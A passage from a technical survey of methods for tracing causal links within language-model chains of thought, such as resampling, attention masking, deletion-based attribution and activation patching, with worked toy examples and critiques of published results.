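Edit 1 makes A more likely, and the output stays A. A fresh draw would have produced B 30% of the time, and an experimenter with a single rollout might have attributed the change to the edit. In general, this sampler switches to another token only if the edit raised that token's probability relative to the original token's. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability.

Reusing the original run's random numbers shows what the model would have written in that particular trace if the edit had been made. Averaged over the random numbers, the edit's effect is the same as with ordinary resampling, but comparing runs that share random numbers can give a less noisy estimate of it as long as the runs stay similar. In tests with two 8-billion-parameter models and 2,000 prompts, text regenerated with the original random numbers was closer to the original text than text regenerated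 with new ones.

However, the runs still diverge. When Chatzi and colleagues changed a story's heroine from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve, the next sentence stayed the same word for word, but the plots soon separated, and a lonely ending became a reunion with a lost love. The random numbers are also tied to token positions. If an edit makes the text one token longer, every later token is sampled with the random numbers previously used for its neighbour, and most of the benefit is lost. Replacing a sentence usually causes this shift, though changing "12" to "13" does not.

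The random numbers used to generate an existing text may not have been saved. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to draw plausible ones afterwards. At each position, the method first draws a total (score plus random number) for the token the model wrote, then draws totals for all other tokens on the condition that they are lower. Subtracting the scores leaves random numbers that would have produced this text. Many sets of numbers would have done so, so the method yields a range of counterfactual texts.

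It also has to assume that the model's software samples with Gumbel-max. Other samplers produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. Suppose a sampler places tokens A, B and C end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with lengths 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and draws the point 0.65, which falls in B. An edit then changes the lengths to 0.10, 0.52 and 0.38. The same point now falls in C, whereas Gumbel-max would have kept B because its probability grew by the largest proportion. Ravfogel and colleagues stress that no amount of data on a model's outputs, with or without interventions, can show which sampler is right. They justify choosing Gumbel-max mainly by precedent in research on decision-making. Running the Gumbel-max sampler from the start, as Chatzi and colleagues do, avoids the problem, but the result then describes the model together with that sampler.

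Another drawback, according to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, is that conditioning on the observed token always raises its probability in the counterfactual. This pulls the edited text towards the original wording, so a graph built this way could understate how much an edit matters for one trace. Many systems, including the one in Bogdan and colleagues' experiments, also sample only from the most likely tokens that together reach a given probability, and Gumbel-max no longer guarantees stability under that restriction.

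### Direct and indirect influence in one number

Whether the noise is fixed or fresh, regenerating the text changes everything after the edit. The result is a total effect, and it can't isolate one link. Three consecutive sentences in the page-number trace show the difficulty:

```
"So, the difference is 187 − 98 = 89."   →  "Wait, that seems quite a large difference."   +0.24
"Wait, that seems quite …"               →  "Let me go through each step again …"          +0.32
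"So, the difference is …"                →  "Let me go through each step again …"          +0.17
```

The result may prompt the recheck directly, or only by prompting the "Wait". These numbers are compatible with both, because replacing the result also changes whether the "Wait" appears. Looking only at rollouts that contain the "Wait" wouldn't settle it, because the model generated the "Wait" itself and the rollouts where it did so may differ in other ways too. Bogdan and colleagues give this as the reason resampling has limited precision for mapping logical connections.

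To separate the direct effect of a change from its total effect, an experimenter has to keep the text between the change and the outcome. Chatzi and colleagues did this with fictional census records. They changed a person's sex, then measured the total effect on income by regenerating all later entries, and the direct effect by keeping the entries in between and regenerating only from income onward. The total effect varied more from person to person. A census record can still make sense with one entry changed, but the same operation in a chain of thought may leave "3 × 4 = 13" followed by "12 − 5 = 7", and the model then has to continue from a text that contradicts itself.

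## Finding edges with the text held fixed

An experimenter can hold the text between a cause and its outcome fixed by feeding the finished trace back into the model instead of letting it write a new one. One forward pass gives the probability of every token in the trace. The experimenter then deletes or hides one earlier part, runs the model again and compares the probabilities. If removing "3 × 4 = 12" makes "12 − 5 = 7" much less probable, the graph gets an arrow from the multiplication to the subtraction.

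One such run tests an earlier unit's effect on all later ones at once. It involves no sampling, so the experimenter doesn't need a hundred rollouts per sentence to average out the noise.

Holding the text fixed can produce a low score for a link that the calculation needs, because the fixed text gives the model hints. Suppose that deleting the first step lowers the probability of the "12" in "12 − 5 = 7" from 0.9 to 0.3. The 12 still stays in the text, and the model may give "− 5 = 7" the same probability as before because it can subtract 5 from that 12. The score is the average drop in log probability over the step's five tokens, which is ln(0.9/0.3)/5, or 0.22. For a 50-token paragraph that used the same number, the score would be 0.022.

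### Masking a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues start from a finished trace, split into sentences. For each sentence S, they prevent every later position from attending to S, in all layers and all attention heads, and leave the text alone. At each later token t they compute KL(t), the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the mask. The score for an arrow to a later sentence F is

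```
effect(S → F)  =  average over tokens t in F of  ln KL(t)
```

The output is a triangular matrix with one entry for each pair of an earlier and a later sentence.

Like the resampling score, an entry doesn't show the direction of the effect. It can also be large when the probability of the written token hasn't changed. If the model wrote the first of three candidate tokens, and a mask changes their probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the divergence is still about 0.04.

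The logarithm has a less obvious effect, because it rewards many small changes over one large change. Take two later sentences of three tokens each:

```
               KL at each token       plain average     average of ln KL
sentence F     0.001, 0.001, 2        0.67              −4.4
sentence G     0.1, 0.1, 0.1          0.10              −2.3
```

Sentence F depends heavily on S for one token, perhaps a number, yet G gets the higher score. For tracing calculations, F should score higher. Wei and colleagues noticed that the published code for *Thought Anchors* omits the logarithm that the paper includes. They tested both versions on four models, and the version without the logarithm did better on all four.

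The method depends on token probabilities capturing what a sentence means and on masking not pushing the model into abnormal behaviour. Bogdan and colleagues checked these assumptions by comparing the masking matrix with the resampling matrix for the same 20 traces. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was positive for 19 of the traces and averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart. They call this substantial, because the resampling scores are noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. It is still too weak to confirm any single arrow. Some of the correlation may come from distance alone, if both methods give higher scores to neighbouring sentences.

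### The number of bits in 66666

The trace about 66666 from the previous section also served as the case study for masking. Once the conversion to decimal has given 19 bits instead of 20, the model has to work out why the two results differ. Bogdan and colleagues picked out five arrows where the matrix had local peaks (the numbers are sentence numbers):

```
12  "… I should make sure that this is correct …"   →   43  "… it's 19 bits."
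43  "… it's 19 bits."                               →   65  "So, why is there a difference?"
12  "… I should make sure that this is correct …"   →   66  "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros …"
```

32  "419,424+6=419,430"                             →   46  "Wait, let me check my calculations again."
32  "419,424+6=419,430"                             →   59  "That seems correct."
```

They interpret the upper group as self-correction, in which the model questions the 20, finds that it conflicts with the 19, and returns to the conflict until it has an explanation. In the lower group, the model gets a first result for the decimal value, decides to check it by recomputing, and then confirms it.

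The arrow from 12 to 66 is the most informative. Sentence 12 also raises the question of whether a leading zero might affect the bit count, and none of the 53 sentences between the two mentions leading zeros. The model could have generated the idea independently at sentence 66, but the effect of the mask suggests that it drew on sentence 12, a link that a reader looking only for the nearest relevant line would miss.

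The arrow from sentence 12 to sentence 43 is harder to interpret. The 19 in sentence 43 repeats the result of sentence 41, "18+1=19 bits", but the list has no arrow from 41. Sentence 41 may still have had an effect, because the list contains only the peaks that the researchers chose to discuss.

Sentence 13, where the model proposes converting to decimal, doesn't appear either, although it had the largest effect of any sentence under resampling. The two results are largely compatible because, with the text fixed, the whole conversion is already there, and the later sentences depend little on the proposal that led to it.

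Bogdan and colleagues describe the self-correction pattern as a tentative circuit. They found it by looking at one matrix alongside one trace's transcript, and did not run a second case study on their other model. Their case study is good evidence that masking can find long-range links worth investigating, but not that such patterns are common.

### Deleting a unit

AttriCoT, from Wei and colleagues at IBM, deletes text instead of masking it. The input is the question and the model's complete output, including the final answer, both divided into units. AttriCoT removes one unit, runs the model on what remains, and records how probable each later unit still is:

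```
L(j)  =  average over tokens in unit j of  ln P( token | everything before it )
```

A linear model then relates L(j) to the presence of the earlier units:

```
L(j)  =  c(j)  +  sum over earlier units i of  b(i, j) × present(i)
```

Here present(i) is 1 if unit i is in the text and 0 if it isn't. The coefficient b(i, j) is the strength of the arrow from i to j, and c(j) is a constant. Wei and colleagues estimate the coefficients and constants by least squares, with an optional penalty that pushes small coefficients towards zero.

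In their experiments they set the penalty to zero, and by default they delete only one unit at a time. The regression then reduces to a subtraction. For a given later unit j, write out the equations with nothing deleted and with unit i deleted:

```
nothing deleted:   c(j) + b(1, j) + … + b(i, j) + …   =   L(j)
unit i deleted:    c(j) + b(1, j) + … +    0    + …   =   L(j) without i

difference:        b(i, j)   =   L(j)  −  L(j) without i
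```

With five earlier units there are six different equations and six unknowns, so the model always fits exactly. Each coefficient is the drop in log probability when its unit is deleted. If deleting "12 − 5 = 7" from the pens trace lowers the answer's average log probability from −0.1 to −1.3, the arrow from that step has strength 1.2, and the typical token of the answer becomes e^1.2, or about 3.3, times less likely. A negative coefficient means that the unit made the later text less likely.

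Because the fit is exact, the default setting also can't test whether the effects of different units are additive. Testing that requires deleting several units together. Wei and colleagues tried a variant that adds an equal number of randomly chosen pairs, but the linear model has no term for the joint effect of two units, so it can only spread that effect over their separate coefficients.

AttriCoT outputs two matrices, one for arrows from the question to the trace and a triangular one for arrows within the trace. It is therefore the only published fixed-text method here that scores the dashed arrow in the pens example, which goes straight from the question to the answer. Bogdan and colleagues' original method covers only sentences of the reasoning, and Chang's DRTC also excludes the question.

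### How AttriCoT scored

To test a set of arrows, Wei and colleagues take one later unit and rank all earlier units by their influence on it. They delete the top-ranked unit, then the top two, and so on, up to 20% of the earlier units. After each step they measure how far the later unit's log probability has fallen. The score is the area under the curve of these drops, averaged over later units and problems. A good ranking puts the units that matter first, so the curve rises quickly and the area is large.

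These are the scores on GSM8K for DS-Qwen-14B, the same model that Bogdan and colleagues studied:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| AttriCoT, single deletions plus pairs | 218.6 |
| AttriCoT, single deletions | 216.7 |
| *Thought Anchors* score, without logarithm | 181.8 |
| *Thought Anchors* score, with logarithm | 169.5 |
| Best prompted language model | 153.5 |
| Approximation that blocks attention in one layer | 111.4 |

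For the prompted entry, a language model read the trace and listed the earlier units that mattered most for each later one. The best result came from an ordinary chat model of the same size, with an example ranking made by AttriCoT in its prompt. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, reached only 142.6 with the same kind of example. Reading the trace gives a rough idea of the arrows, but on this test it does worse than intervening.

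The gap between 216.7 and 181.8 may come from what the two methods measure after deleting text, so it is not evidence that deletion works better than masking. Wei and colleagues reimplemented the *Thought Anchors* method, and their description of removed units and realigned tokens suggests that their version deletes text, as AttriCoT does. AttriCoT then uses the probability of the tokens that the model wrote, while *Thought Anchors* uses the change in the whole distribution.

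The test also favours AttriCoT because it deletes units and measures the drop in log probability, which is how AttriCoT computes its scores. AttriCoT ranks first the unit whose deletion causes the largest drop, so no other ranking can beat it when the test deletes a single unit. Another ranking can win only when the test deletes several units and their combined effect differs from the sum of their individual effects. The result confirms that single deletions are a fair guide to the effect of deleting several units, which isn't trivial, but it doesn't show that the model depended on those units when it wrote the trace.

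AttriCoT with single deletions beat the *Thought Anchors* score in 19 of the 20 combinations of four models and five datasets. The exception was Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, with 291.7 against 292.4, which is a tie because each figure has a standard error of about 3. The other three models' margins on ZebraLogic were also small, between 0.3% and 4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they ranged from 12% to 21%. Both datasets tend to produce long traces, so length alone can't explain why the advantage nearly disappears on ZebraLogic.

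### Does the model go back to the question?

Wei and colleagues used the matrices to see when a trace relies on the question. For each unit of the output, they divided the average strength of the arrows from the question by the average strength of all arrows into that unit. The ratio starts high, as the model restates the problem, and falls as the model builds on its own reasoning. It begins to rise again between 20% and 40% of the way through the trace and peaks between 50% and 80%, with later peaks on harder problems.

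They suggest that the model has reached an answer by then and is checking it against the question, and they plan to test this. This explanation fits how reasoning models often write, but part of the rise could come from the way they calculate the ratio. They found that influence fades within a few steps and then levels off into a long, weak tail, so as a trace grows, more of the earlier units are distant ones with scores near zero, which lowers the average over all units.

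An invented example shows how strong this can be. Suppose the question has three units that always score 0.1, the latest four reasoning units score 0.3, and all older ones score 0.01:

| Reasoning units so far | Average for question | Average for all | Ratio | Question's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.120 | 0.8 | 19% |
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.043 | 2.3 | 16% |

The ratio nearly triples even though the question matters exactly as much as before. Wei and colleagues also plotted the question's share of the total, which mostly declines along the trace. They corrected a similar distortion in another measure, where averaging over fewer and fewer later units made the last steps look very influential. Dilution doesn't explain why the ratio falls again after its peak. A return to the question remains plausible, but the share of the total supports it less than the ratio does.

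### Blocking one chunk at one position

Chang's DRTC measures effects only at the points where the model seems undecided. It gives every position t in the trace a score:

```
pivot score(t)  =  entropy(t)  +  ( 1 − margin(t) )  +  0.5 × shift(t)
```

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The margin is the gap between the two most likely tokens. The shift compares the model's average prediction over the five tokens before t with its average over the five after. DRTC selects the eight highest-scoring positions, at least four tokens apart, as pivots.

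At each pivot, and for each earlier 16-token chunk, DRTC stops that single position from attending to the chunk, in all layers and heads. Every other position keeps its normal access. The measurement uses the vector s, which holds the log probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary at the pivot:

```
change(k, i)  =  s at pivot k  −  s at pivot k with chunk i blocked
direction     =  ( s at last pivot − s at first pivot ),  scaled to length 1
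δ(k, i)       =  change(k, i) · direction
score(i)      =  sum over pivots k of  u(k) × w(k, i) × δ(k, i)
```

The weight u is larger for pivots with higher scores. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is small when blocking the chunk barely weakens the model's top choice at the pivot. The δ values form a matrix of eight pivots by all chunks, which the last line reduces to one signed score per chunk.

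For illustration, take a vocabulary with only three tokens:

```
                               "So"    "Now"   "Wait"
first pivot                    0.2     0.2     0.6
last pivot                     0.6     0.2     0.2
pivot in between               0.5     0.2     0.3
same pivot, chunk blocked      0.3     0.2     0.5
```

The direction points from "Wait" towards "So". With access to the chunk, the model was more likely to write "So" and less likely to write "Wait" at the pivot in between, so δ is positive, about 0.72. In Chang's terms, the chunk steered the model the way the trace went.

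It is doubtful that this vector captures the direction of the reasoning. The first and last pivots come before different words in different sentences, so their difference partly reflects which words were likely to come next. Log probabilities also give a lot of weight to tokens that the model would almost never write. A token's log probability changes by 6.9 when its probability falls from one in a billion to one in a trillion, but by only 2.3 when it falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Chang tried other ways to estimate the direction and found that the rankings of chunks hardly changed, but those estimates use the same kind of vector.

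### How concentrated the influence is

Chang ran DRTC on 24 mathematics problems with four small reasoning models. The most influential 5% of chunks held between 23% and 28% of the total influence, depending on the model. On 500 MATH problems with one of the models, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they held 21%. The influence is more concentrated than it would be if the scores were random draws from a normal distribution around zero, in which case the top 5% would hold about 15%. A graph of only the top chunks would be easy to read but would leave out about three quarters of the influence DRTC measured.

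A control on the 500 problems compared the effect of blocking the spans of text that DRTC associates with each pivot with the effect of blocking random spans of the same length. The associated spans had the larger average effect in 355 problems (71%), far more than chance would produce. But Chang drew the random spans uniformly from the trace and didn't match their distance to the pivot. Chunks next to a pivot had two to three times the influence of chunks at least five away, so closeness could explain some of the difference. Any random span after the pivot would also have had no effect, because a position can't attend to later text.

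The rankings depend strongly on the number of pivots, but most other settings had little effect. The median rank correlation with the original ranking, which used eight pivots, was 0.34 with four pivots and 0.73 with twelve.

Some of the individual scores are easier to explain than others. In a problem about a polynomial with rational coefficients, the top chunk, at +3.40, contains the rule that irrational roots come in pairs, which is the key to the solution. The second-ranked chunk, at −1.99, is the opening, "Okay, let me try to tackle this problem". Nearly the same opening also ranks second in another trace by the same model, but at +2.22, and "Okay, let's try to solve this problem" ranks second in a trace by a different model, at −2.70. An opening might set the style of everything that follows, but it is hard to see why it should steer one solution forwards and another backwards. Chang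 suggests that such text has a weak, possibly noisy influence, so its high rank in these traces suggests a problem with the score.

Some evidence suggests that highly ranked chunks affect the answer. Chang partly blended a chunk's embeddings with other values and measured the log probability of the correct answer. Blending the top-ranked chunk lowered this log probability by a median of 0.34 more than blending a random chunk from the same quarter of the trace, and the top chunk had the larger effect in 14 of 19 problems. However, the 19 problems had passed a stability filter, and the 0.34 comes from the best of several settings.

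### What each method counts as direct

In the pens trace, the first step can influence the final "7" along three routes, and the methods differ in which of these they measure:

| Route from the first step to the answer | Masking | Deletion | DRTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the first step itself | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| Through hidden states at the second step | Measured | Measured | Left intact |
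| Through the written "12" in the second step | Left intact | Left intact | Left intact |

Masking and deletion cut the first step off from everything that follows. The text of the second step stays the same, but the model computes its hidden states without the first step. In a graph whose nodes are pieces of text, this isolates the first step's direct effect. DRTC blocks the first step at only one position, so information that other positions have already copied from it remains, a limit Chang acknowledges. DRTC therefore measures a direct effect only if hidden states are nodes too.

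So a chunk with a DRTC score near zero may still be important, because the pivot may get the same information from a later position, such as a full stop just past the chunk boundary. Chang also compared DRTC with occlusion, which erases a chunk's representation, and found a median rank correlation of only 0.30.

### Situations the model never meets

Deletion and masking both mix the effect of losing information with the model's reaction to an abnormal input. Deleting "12 − 5 = 7" from the pens trace leaves "3 × 4 = 12. Answer: 7". The 7 now looks like an error because the preceding text suggests 12. Its probability would fall even in a model that had worked out the 7 from the question alone, so the resulting arrow would be false. Deletion also moves all later tokens to earlier positions.

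Masking keeps the positions and the visible wording, but it puts the model in a state that no text would produce. Later tokens can't attend to the masked sentence, and because attention weights add up to 1, the weight it would have received goes to other tokens. If the sentence had 30% of the attention at some position, every other weight there grows by a factor of 1.43 before any further effects. This changes the hidden state even when the sentence contained nothing useful. Bogdan and colleagues list the unfamiliar input as a limitation of their method.

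DRTC causes the least disruption because only one position has a gap. But it selects the positions where the model is most uncertain, and a small disturbance can shift the probabilities more easily there than elsewhere.

An experimenter could separate the effect of lost information from that of disturbance by hiding an irrelevant passage of the same length at the same distance and subtracting its effect. For deletion, the experimenter could instead fill the gap with a neutral sentence so that the text still reads naturally. Neither control works when the missing step is what makes the answer look right, as when "Answer: 7" follows only "3 × 4 = 12". Resampling or editing a number by hand tests such a link better.

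## Finding edges between layers by patching activations

An experimenter can use activation patching on single hidden states to find where the model keeps the value from the second step of the pens trace until it answers, and in which layers that value moves. Masking and deletion can show that the answer depends on the second step, but not these details.

### Swapping one state

The method needs two texts that have the same number of tokens but lead to different answers. If the question has "2 boxes" instead of "3 boxes", the trace becomes "2 × 4 = 8. 8 − 5 = 3. Answer: 3". Both traces have 15 tokens as long as each number counts as one. The experimenter then does the following:

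1. Run the model on the original text up to "Answer:" and store every hidden state. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on the changed text up to the same point.
3. Run the changed text again, but at one position and layer, insert the stored state from the clean run. The layers above compute as usual.
4. Compare how strongly the model prefers the original answer in the three runs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other positions and layers.

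A common measure of preference is the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities, and here the difference is the logit of "7" minus that of "3". Suppose it is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the changed run. The experimenter patches the result of the second step, where the clean text has "7" and the changed text has "3", after layer 10. The difference rises to +2:

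```
recovery  =  ( patched − changed ) / ( clean − changed )
          =  ( 2 − (−4) ) / ( 4 − (−4) )
          =  6 / 8  =  0.75
```

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. Recovery can also be below 0 or above 1.

Repeating this over the grid gives a map. Here is an invented one for model A from the first section, which takes its answer from the second step, assuming it has 28 layers:

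| After layer | Number of boxes in question | Result of step 1 | Result of step 2 | Colon after "Answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

The scores in the top and bottom rows follow partly from the architecture. After layer 28, only the state at the colon can affect the next token, so it scores exactly 1 and the others score 0. At layer 0, patching the second step's result is the same as changing the written "3" to "7", and the colon scores 0 because it is the same token in both texts. The rows in between suggest that the value moves from the second step to the colon between layers 10 and 20.

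The first two columns are zero because the changed text still contains "8 − 5 = 3", and model A copies its answer from there. Patching a fixed text, like masking, misses any influence that passes through later written tokens. In model B, which works out the answer from the question, the high scores in the lower rows would be in the first column.

An experimenter can also patch in the opposite direction, from the changed run into the clean one. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) does this and measures how far the log probability of the correct answer falls:

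```
effect(i, l)  =  ln p( answer | clean )  −  ln p( answer | clean, with state (i, l) from changed run )
```

The two directions can give different results. Suppose that both the "7" and the full stop after it store the value, and the colon can read it from either. Copying one clean state into the changed run may restore the answer, which shows that this state can be enough to produce it. Copying one changed state into the clean run may have little effect, because the other state still holds the original value. A large effect in the clean run is therefore good evidence that the model needed the state, but a small effect doesn't show that the model didn't use it.

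### From a node to a single link

A recovery of 0.75 identifies an important node, but not an edge. The patched state can affect later layers at the same token or later ones, so the value may have gone from the "7" straight to the colon, or first to the full stop and then to the colon. The score is the same in both cases. Two high scores also don't prove that one node feeds the other, since the nodes may lie on separate routes.

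Path patching isolates the link between two parts of a model, a sender and a receiver, by changing the sender's state only for the receiver. The experimenter runs the model on the changed text but gives the receiver the sender's state from the original text. Every other part of the model still gets the sender's state from the changed text, and everything after the receiver runs normally.

For example, the sender could be the state at the "7" after layer 10, and the receiver the attention at the colon in layer 11. If patching this link raises the logit difference from −4 to −2, its recovery is 0.25, compared with 0.75 for patching the state as a whole. The rest of the state's effect reaches the answer through other links. Each layer only adds to a hidden state, so the value at the "7" remains available, and many of these links may join the same two positions a layer or two later.

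An attention link can be split further, as Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, do. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value at every position, and combines them like this:

```
weight(t, i)     =  softmax over i ≤ t of  query(t) · key(i) / √d
head output(t)   =  W × sum over i ≤ t of  weight(t, i) × value(i)
```

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1, and W is a matrix that converts the result into a contribution to the hidden state. Patching the value at the "7" tests what the head copies, while patching the key or the query tests how the head selects the position to copy from. In the pens example, the two texts have a number in the same place, so most of the effect would probably run through the value.

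### Blocking attention in a few layers

Masking can also show roughly when information moves, if the experimenter applies it to only a few layers at a time. This doesn't require a second text. Suppose the model gives "7" a probability of 0.95, and the experimenter stops the colon from attending to the second step's result in one window of layers after another:

| Blocked layers | Probability of "7" |
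|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| 1–5 | 0.94 |
| 6–10 | 0.90 |
| 11–15 | 0.35 |
| 16–20 | 0.88 |
| 21–28 | 0.95 |

In this invented example, most of the transfer happens in layers 11 to 15. The width of the window is a compromise. If it covers a single layer, the model may fetch the value in the next layer instead, so no window appears to matter. If it covers all layers, as in Bogdan and colleagues' masking, the result doesn't show which layers carry the transfer.

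### Tracing back from the answer

Testing every link in a long trace is impractical, so some researchers start at the answer and follow only the strongest links backwards. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) did an early version of this with Llama-2 7B in *How to think step-by-step*. They used logic problems about fictional creatures. For example, the model might combine "Max is a lempus" and "Lempuses are tumpuses" into "Max is a tumpus". Because the solutions had a fixed format, they could divide each one into the same ten subtasks.

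They scored the attention heads mostly by patching, and found that about 400 of the 1,024 heads were enough to keep more than 90% of the original accuracy. They then looked for the heads whose output pointed to the answer token, and found them all in the second half of the model. From these they worked backwards to find which positions each head attended to and which earlier heads had written the relevant content there.

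The routes led back to the question, the model's own written steps, and the worked examples in the prompt, often in parallel. Deductions drew on earlier written steps, while copying a fact drew on the question. Dutta and colleagues used interventions only to score the heads. They inferred the links between heads from attention and from the tokens that the heads' outputs resembled, so these links are better read as hypotheses.

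*Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions* (Wang, Wan et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to commonsense questions, such as whether Harry Potter can book a flight on Asiana Airlines. Google's Gemma 2 9B generates the statements that he is a fictional character and that such characters can't book flights, followed by "Thus, Harry Potter cannot book a flight on Asiana Airlines" and the answer no.

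Their token back-tracing starts at the final "no":

1. GPT-4 changes three or four words of the input so that the model predicts a different next word.
2. Activation patching identifies the five attention heads with the largest direct effect on the original word.
3. In these heads, the researchers pick the two earlier tokens that receive the most attention.
4. They repeat the procedure from those tokens until they reach the question.

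To measure the effect of a head, they divide the probability of the predicted word by the total probability of the ten most likely words. When they used the plain logit, they kept finding heads that raised the logits of "fictional", "wizard" and "British" at once.

The word "Thus" needed a special version of the method. Its middle layers contain a lot of information about the answer, but almost none of it is visible in the last layer. An experimenter who looks only at the final output would therefore miss it. Wang and colleagues instead patched heads up to layer 30 and measured the effect on the answer's probability as read from the hidden state after that layer. Three heads in layer 25 stood out, and they attended mainly to the word that states the key fact. The whole path is

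```
"no"  ←  "cannot"  ←  "Thus"  ←  "fictional"  ←  "Harry Potter" and end of question
```

With 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, they describe three stages, here in the order in which the model goes through them:

- At the subject's name, the model gathers related facts, such as "wizard" and "fictional", and spreads them to later positions like the end of the question.
- When it is about to state a fact, attention heads collect several candidates, and feed-forward layers move the most suitable one to the top.
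- For the conclusion and the answer, attention heads bring the earlier information together, and feed-forward layers strengthen the result.

Wang and colleagues studied the StrategyQA dataset most closely. On it, the position that predicts the answer contains almost no information about the answer in the first 24 of Gemma's 42 layers. From layer 25 to 33, "yes" and "no" are about equally strong, and at layer 34 the correct answer becomes the stronger of the two. Wang and colleagues found this by translating hidden states directly into vocabulary tokens. They did not use patching for this part because it took five minutes per example on a 7-billion-parameter model.

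They checked the result by disabling the ten most important heads, which lowered the probability of the key fact or the correct answer by 30–60%. Disabling ten random heads lowered it by at most 2%. Disabling the feed-forward layer that ranks the candidate facts lowered the probability of the chosen fact by 42% in Gemma and 52% in Llama-2 7B. The stages were similar in both models, but the first stage was less prominent on CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, probably because their questions already contain the relevant facts.

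The check confirms that the heads matter, though random heads are a weak baseline because the tested heads were chosen for their effect on the same prediction. It doesn't test the arrows, which could be wrong because a head can attend strongly to "Thus" and copy little information from it. Haklay and colleagues raise the same doubt about using attention as evidence for links. Path patching from "Thus" to "cannot" would test that arrow directly. The procedure also always selects a few tokens, even when the influence is spread over hundreds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume only sparse connections matter and may miss subtler ones.

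### Keeping positions apart in an automatic search

Automatic circuit discovery scores all links between a model's components and keeps the strongest ones. Most methods add up a link's scores over all token positions. Haklay and colleagues show that this can go wrong in two ways. Positive and negative scores can cancel, as they can in any merged node, and a link that scores 2 at each of 60 positions (120 in total) outranks a link that scores 100 at a single crucial position.

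They measured both problems in GPT-2 small on a task where the model must identify which of two people receives a drink. Cancellation between positions changed 17.1% of the links in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when they applied one scoring rule to different samples. For the second problem, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%. These prompts have only about a dozen words, while a trace with thousands of tokens has many more positions across which scores can cancel or accumulate.

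Their own method scores each link separately at each position, using gradients to approximate patching. In one test, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and in the changed prompts the war starts in 1701 instead. Circuits that treat positions separately matched the full model's predictions about as well as ordinary circuits, with orders of magnitude fewer links.

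All prompts in that test have the same length. For prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide the text into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They call this division a schema and have a language model write it. The model's schemas worked about as well as human ones when they told the language model which tokens mattered most for the model under study. Without that information, it put all four digits of the starting year in one span, while the human schema split the year in the middle, and small circuits became less accurate.

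Schemas are hard to use on a chain of thought for two reasons. The score of a link between spans is still a sum over token positions, so opposite effects within a span can cancel. Every example must also contain the same spans in the same order, but one trace may contain two checks of its result and another none. A schema for a single kind of step, such as a multiplication, seems more realistic than one for a whole trace.

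### When the two traces don't line up

Patching the pens trace was easy because the changed trace had the same wording. Given "2 boxes", a real model might write "Two boxes hold 8 pens, so 3 are left", and then no position corresponds to the "12". Even with identical wording, positions can shift if the tokenizer splits numbers into digits. "12" then has two tokens and "8" has one, so every later position is off by at least one. An experimenter can choose numbers of equal length in multi-step arithmetic, the setting that Kudo and colleagues (2026) study, but has much less control over free-form traces.

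The experimenter can make the positions match by forcing the original wording on the changed run and updating the numbers. But someone then has to find every line that depends on the change, and the model might never have written the resulting text. The experimenter could instead change only the question and leave the trace alone. Then "2 boxes" in the question comes before "3 × 4 = 12" in the trace, and the patch partly measures how the model handles a contradiction.

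Several studies from 2026 avoid the problem by patching into a single position. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, take the hidden state of one token in a trace for a GSM8K problem. They insert it into the same layer at the end of a prompt that asks only for the answer, and check whether the model answers correctly. States from traces with a wrong answer were often enough to produce the correct one, although useful states were sparser there than in correct traces. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same setup but patches only three late layers in each of two models, to limit computation.

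A successful patch of this kind shows that a state contains enough information to produce the answer in a new context, but not that the model used that state in the original trace. The method also gives each token a single score and doesn't identify edges between tokens.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, patch attention heads instead. They prompt Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to introduce its answer with "The answer is", both with and without prior reasoning. The position right after this phrase is common to both runs, so they copy head outputs from each reasoning token into that position in the run without reasoning. Patching single heads had no meaningful effect, but patching groups of heads moved the run without reasoning towards the run with reasoning. Head outputs from the reasoning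 for a different problem had a similar but smaller effect, so part of the effect doesn't depend on the numbers in the problem.

Disabling the most effective group lowered accuracy with reasoning from 66% to 0%, while disabling a random group lowered it to 38%. The test had 32 problems, so these percentages represent 21, 0 and 12 correct answers. Dura and colleagues also averaged the tokens' effects by part of speech, which makes the results less noisy but hides which line of the trace mattered. Patching took about 30 seconds per token even with this small model, so a trace of 4,208 tokens would take about 35 hours.

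These were short, prompted chains of thought. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) studied distilled versions of DeepSeek R1, which are reasoning models, and found that small changes to activations in the reasoning can flip the final answer. This is evidence that the answer depends on the reasoning, but it doesn't show how.

### What to patch in

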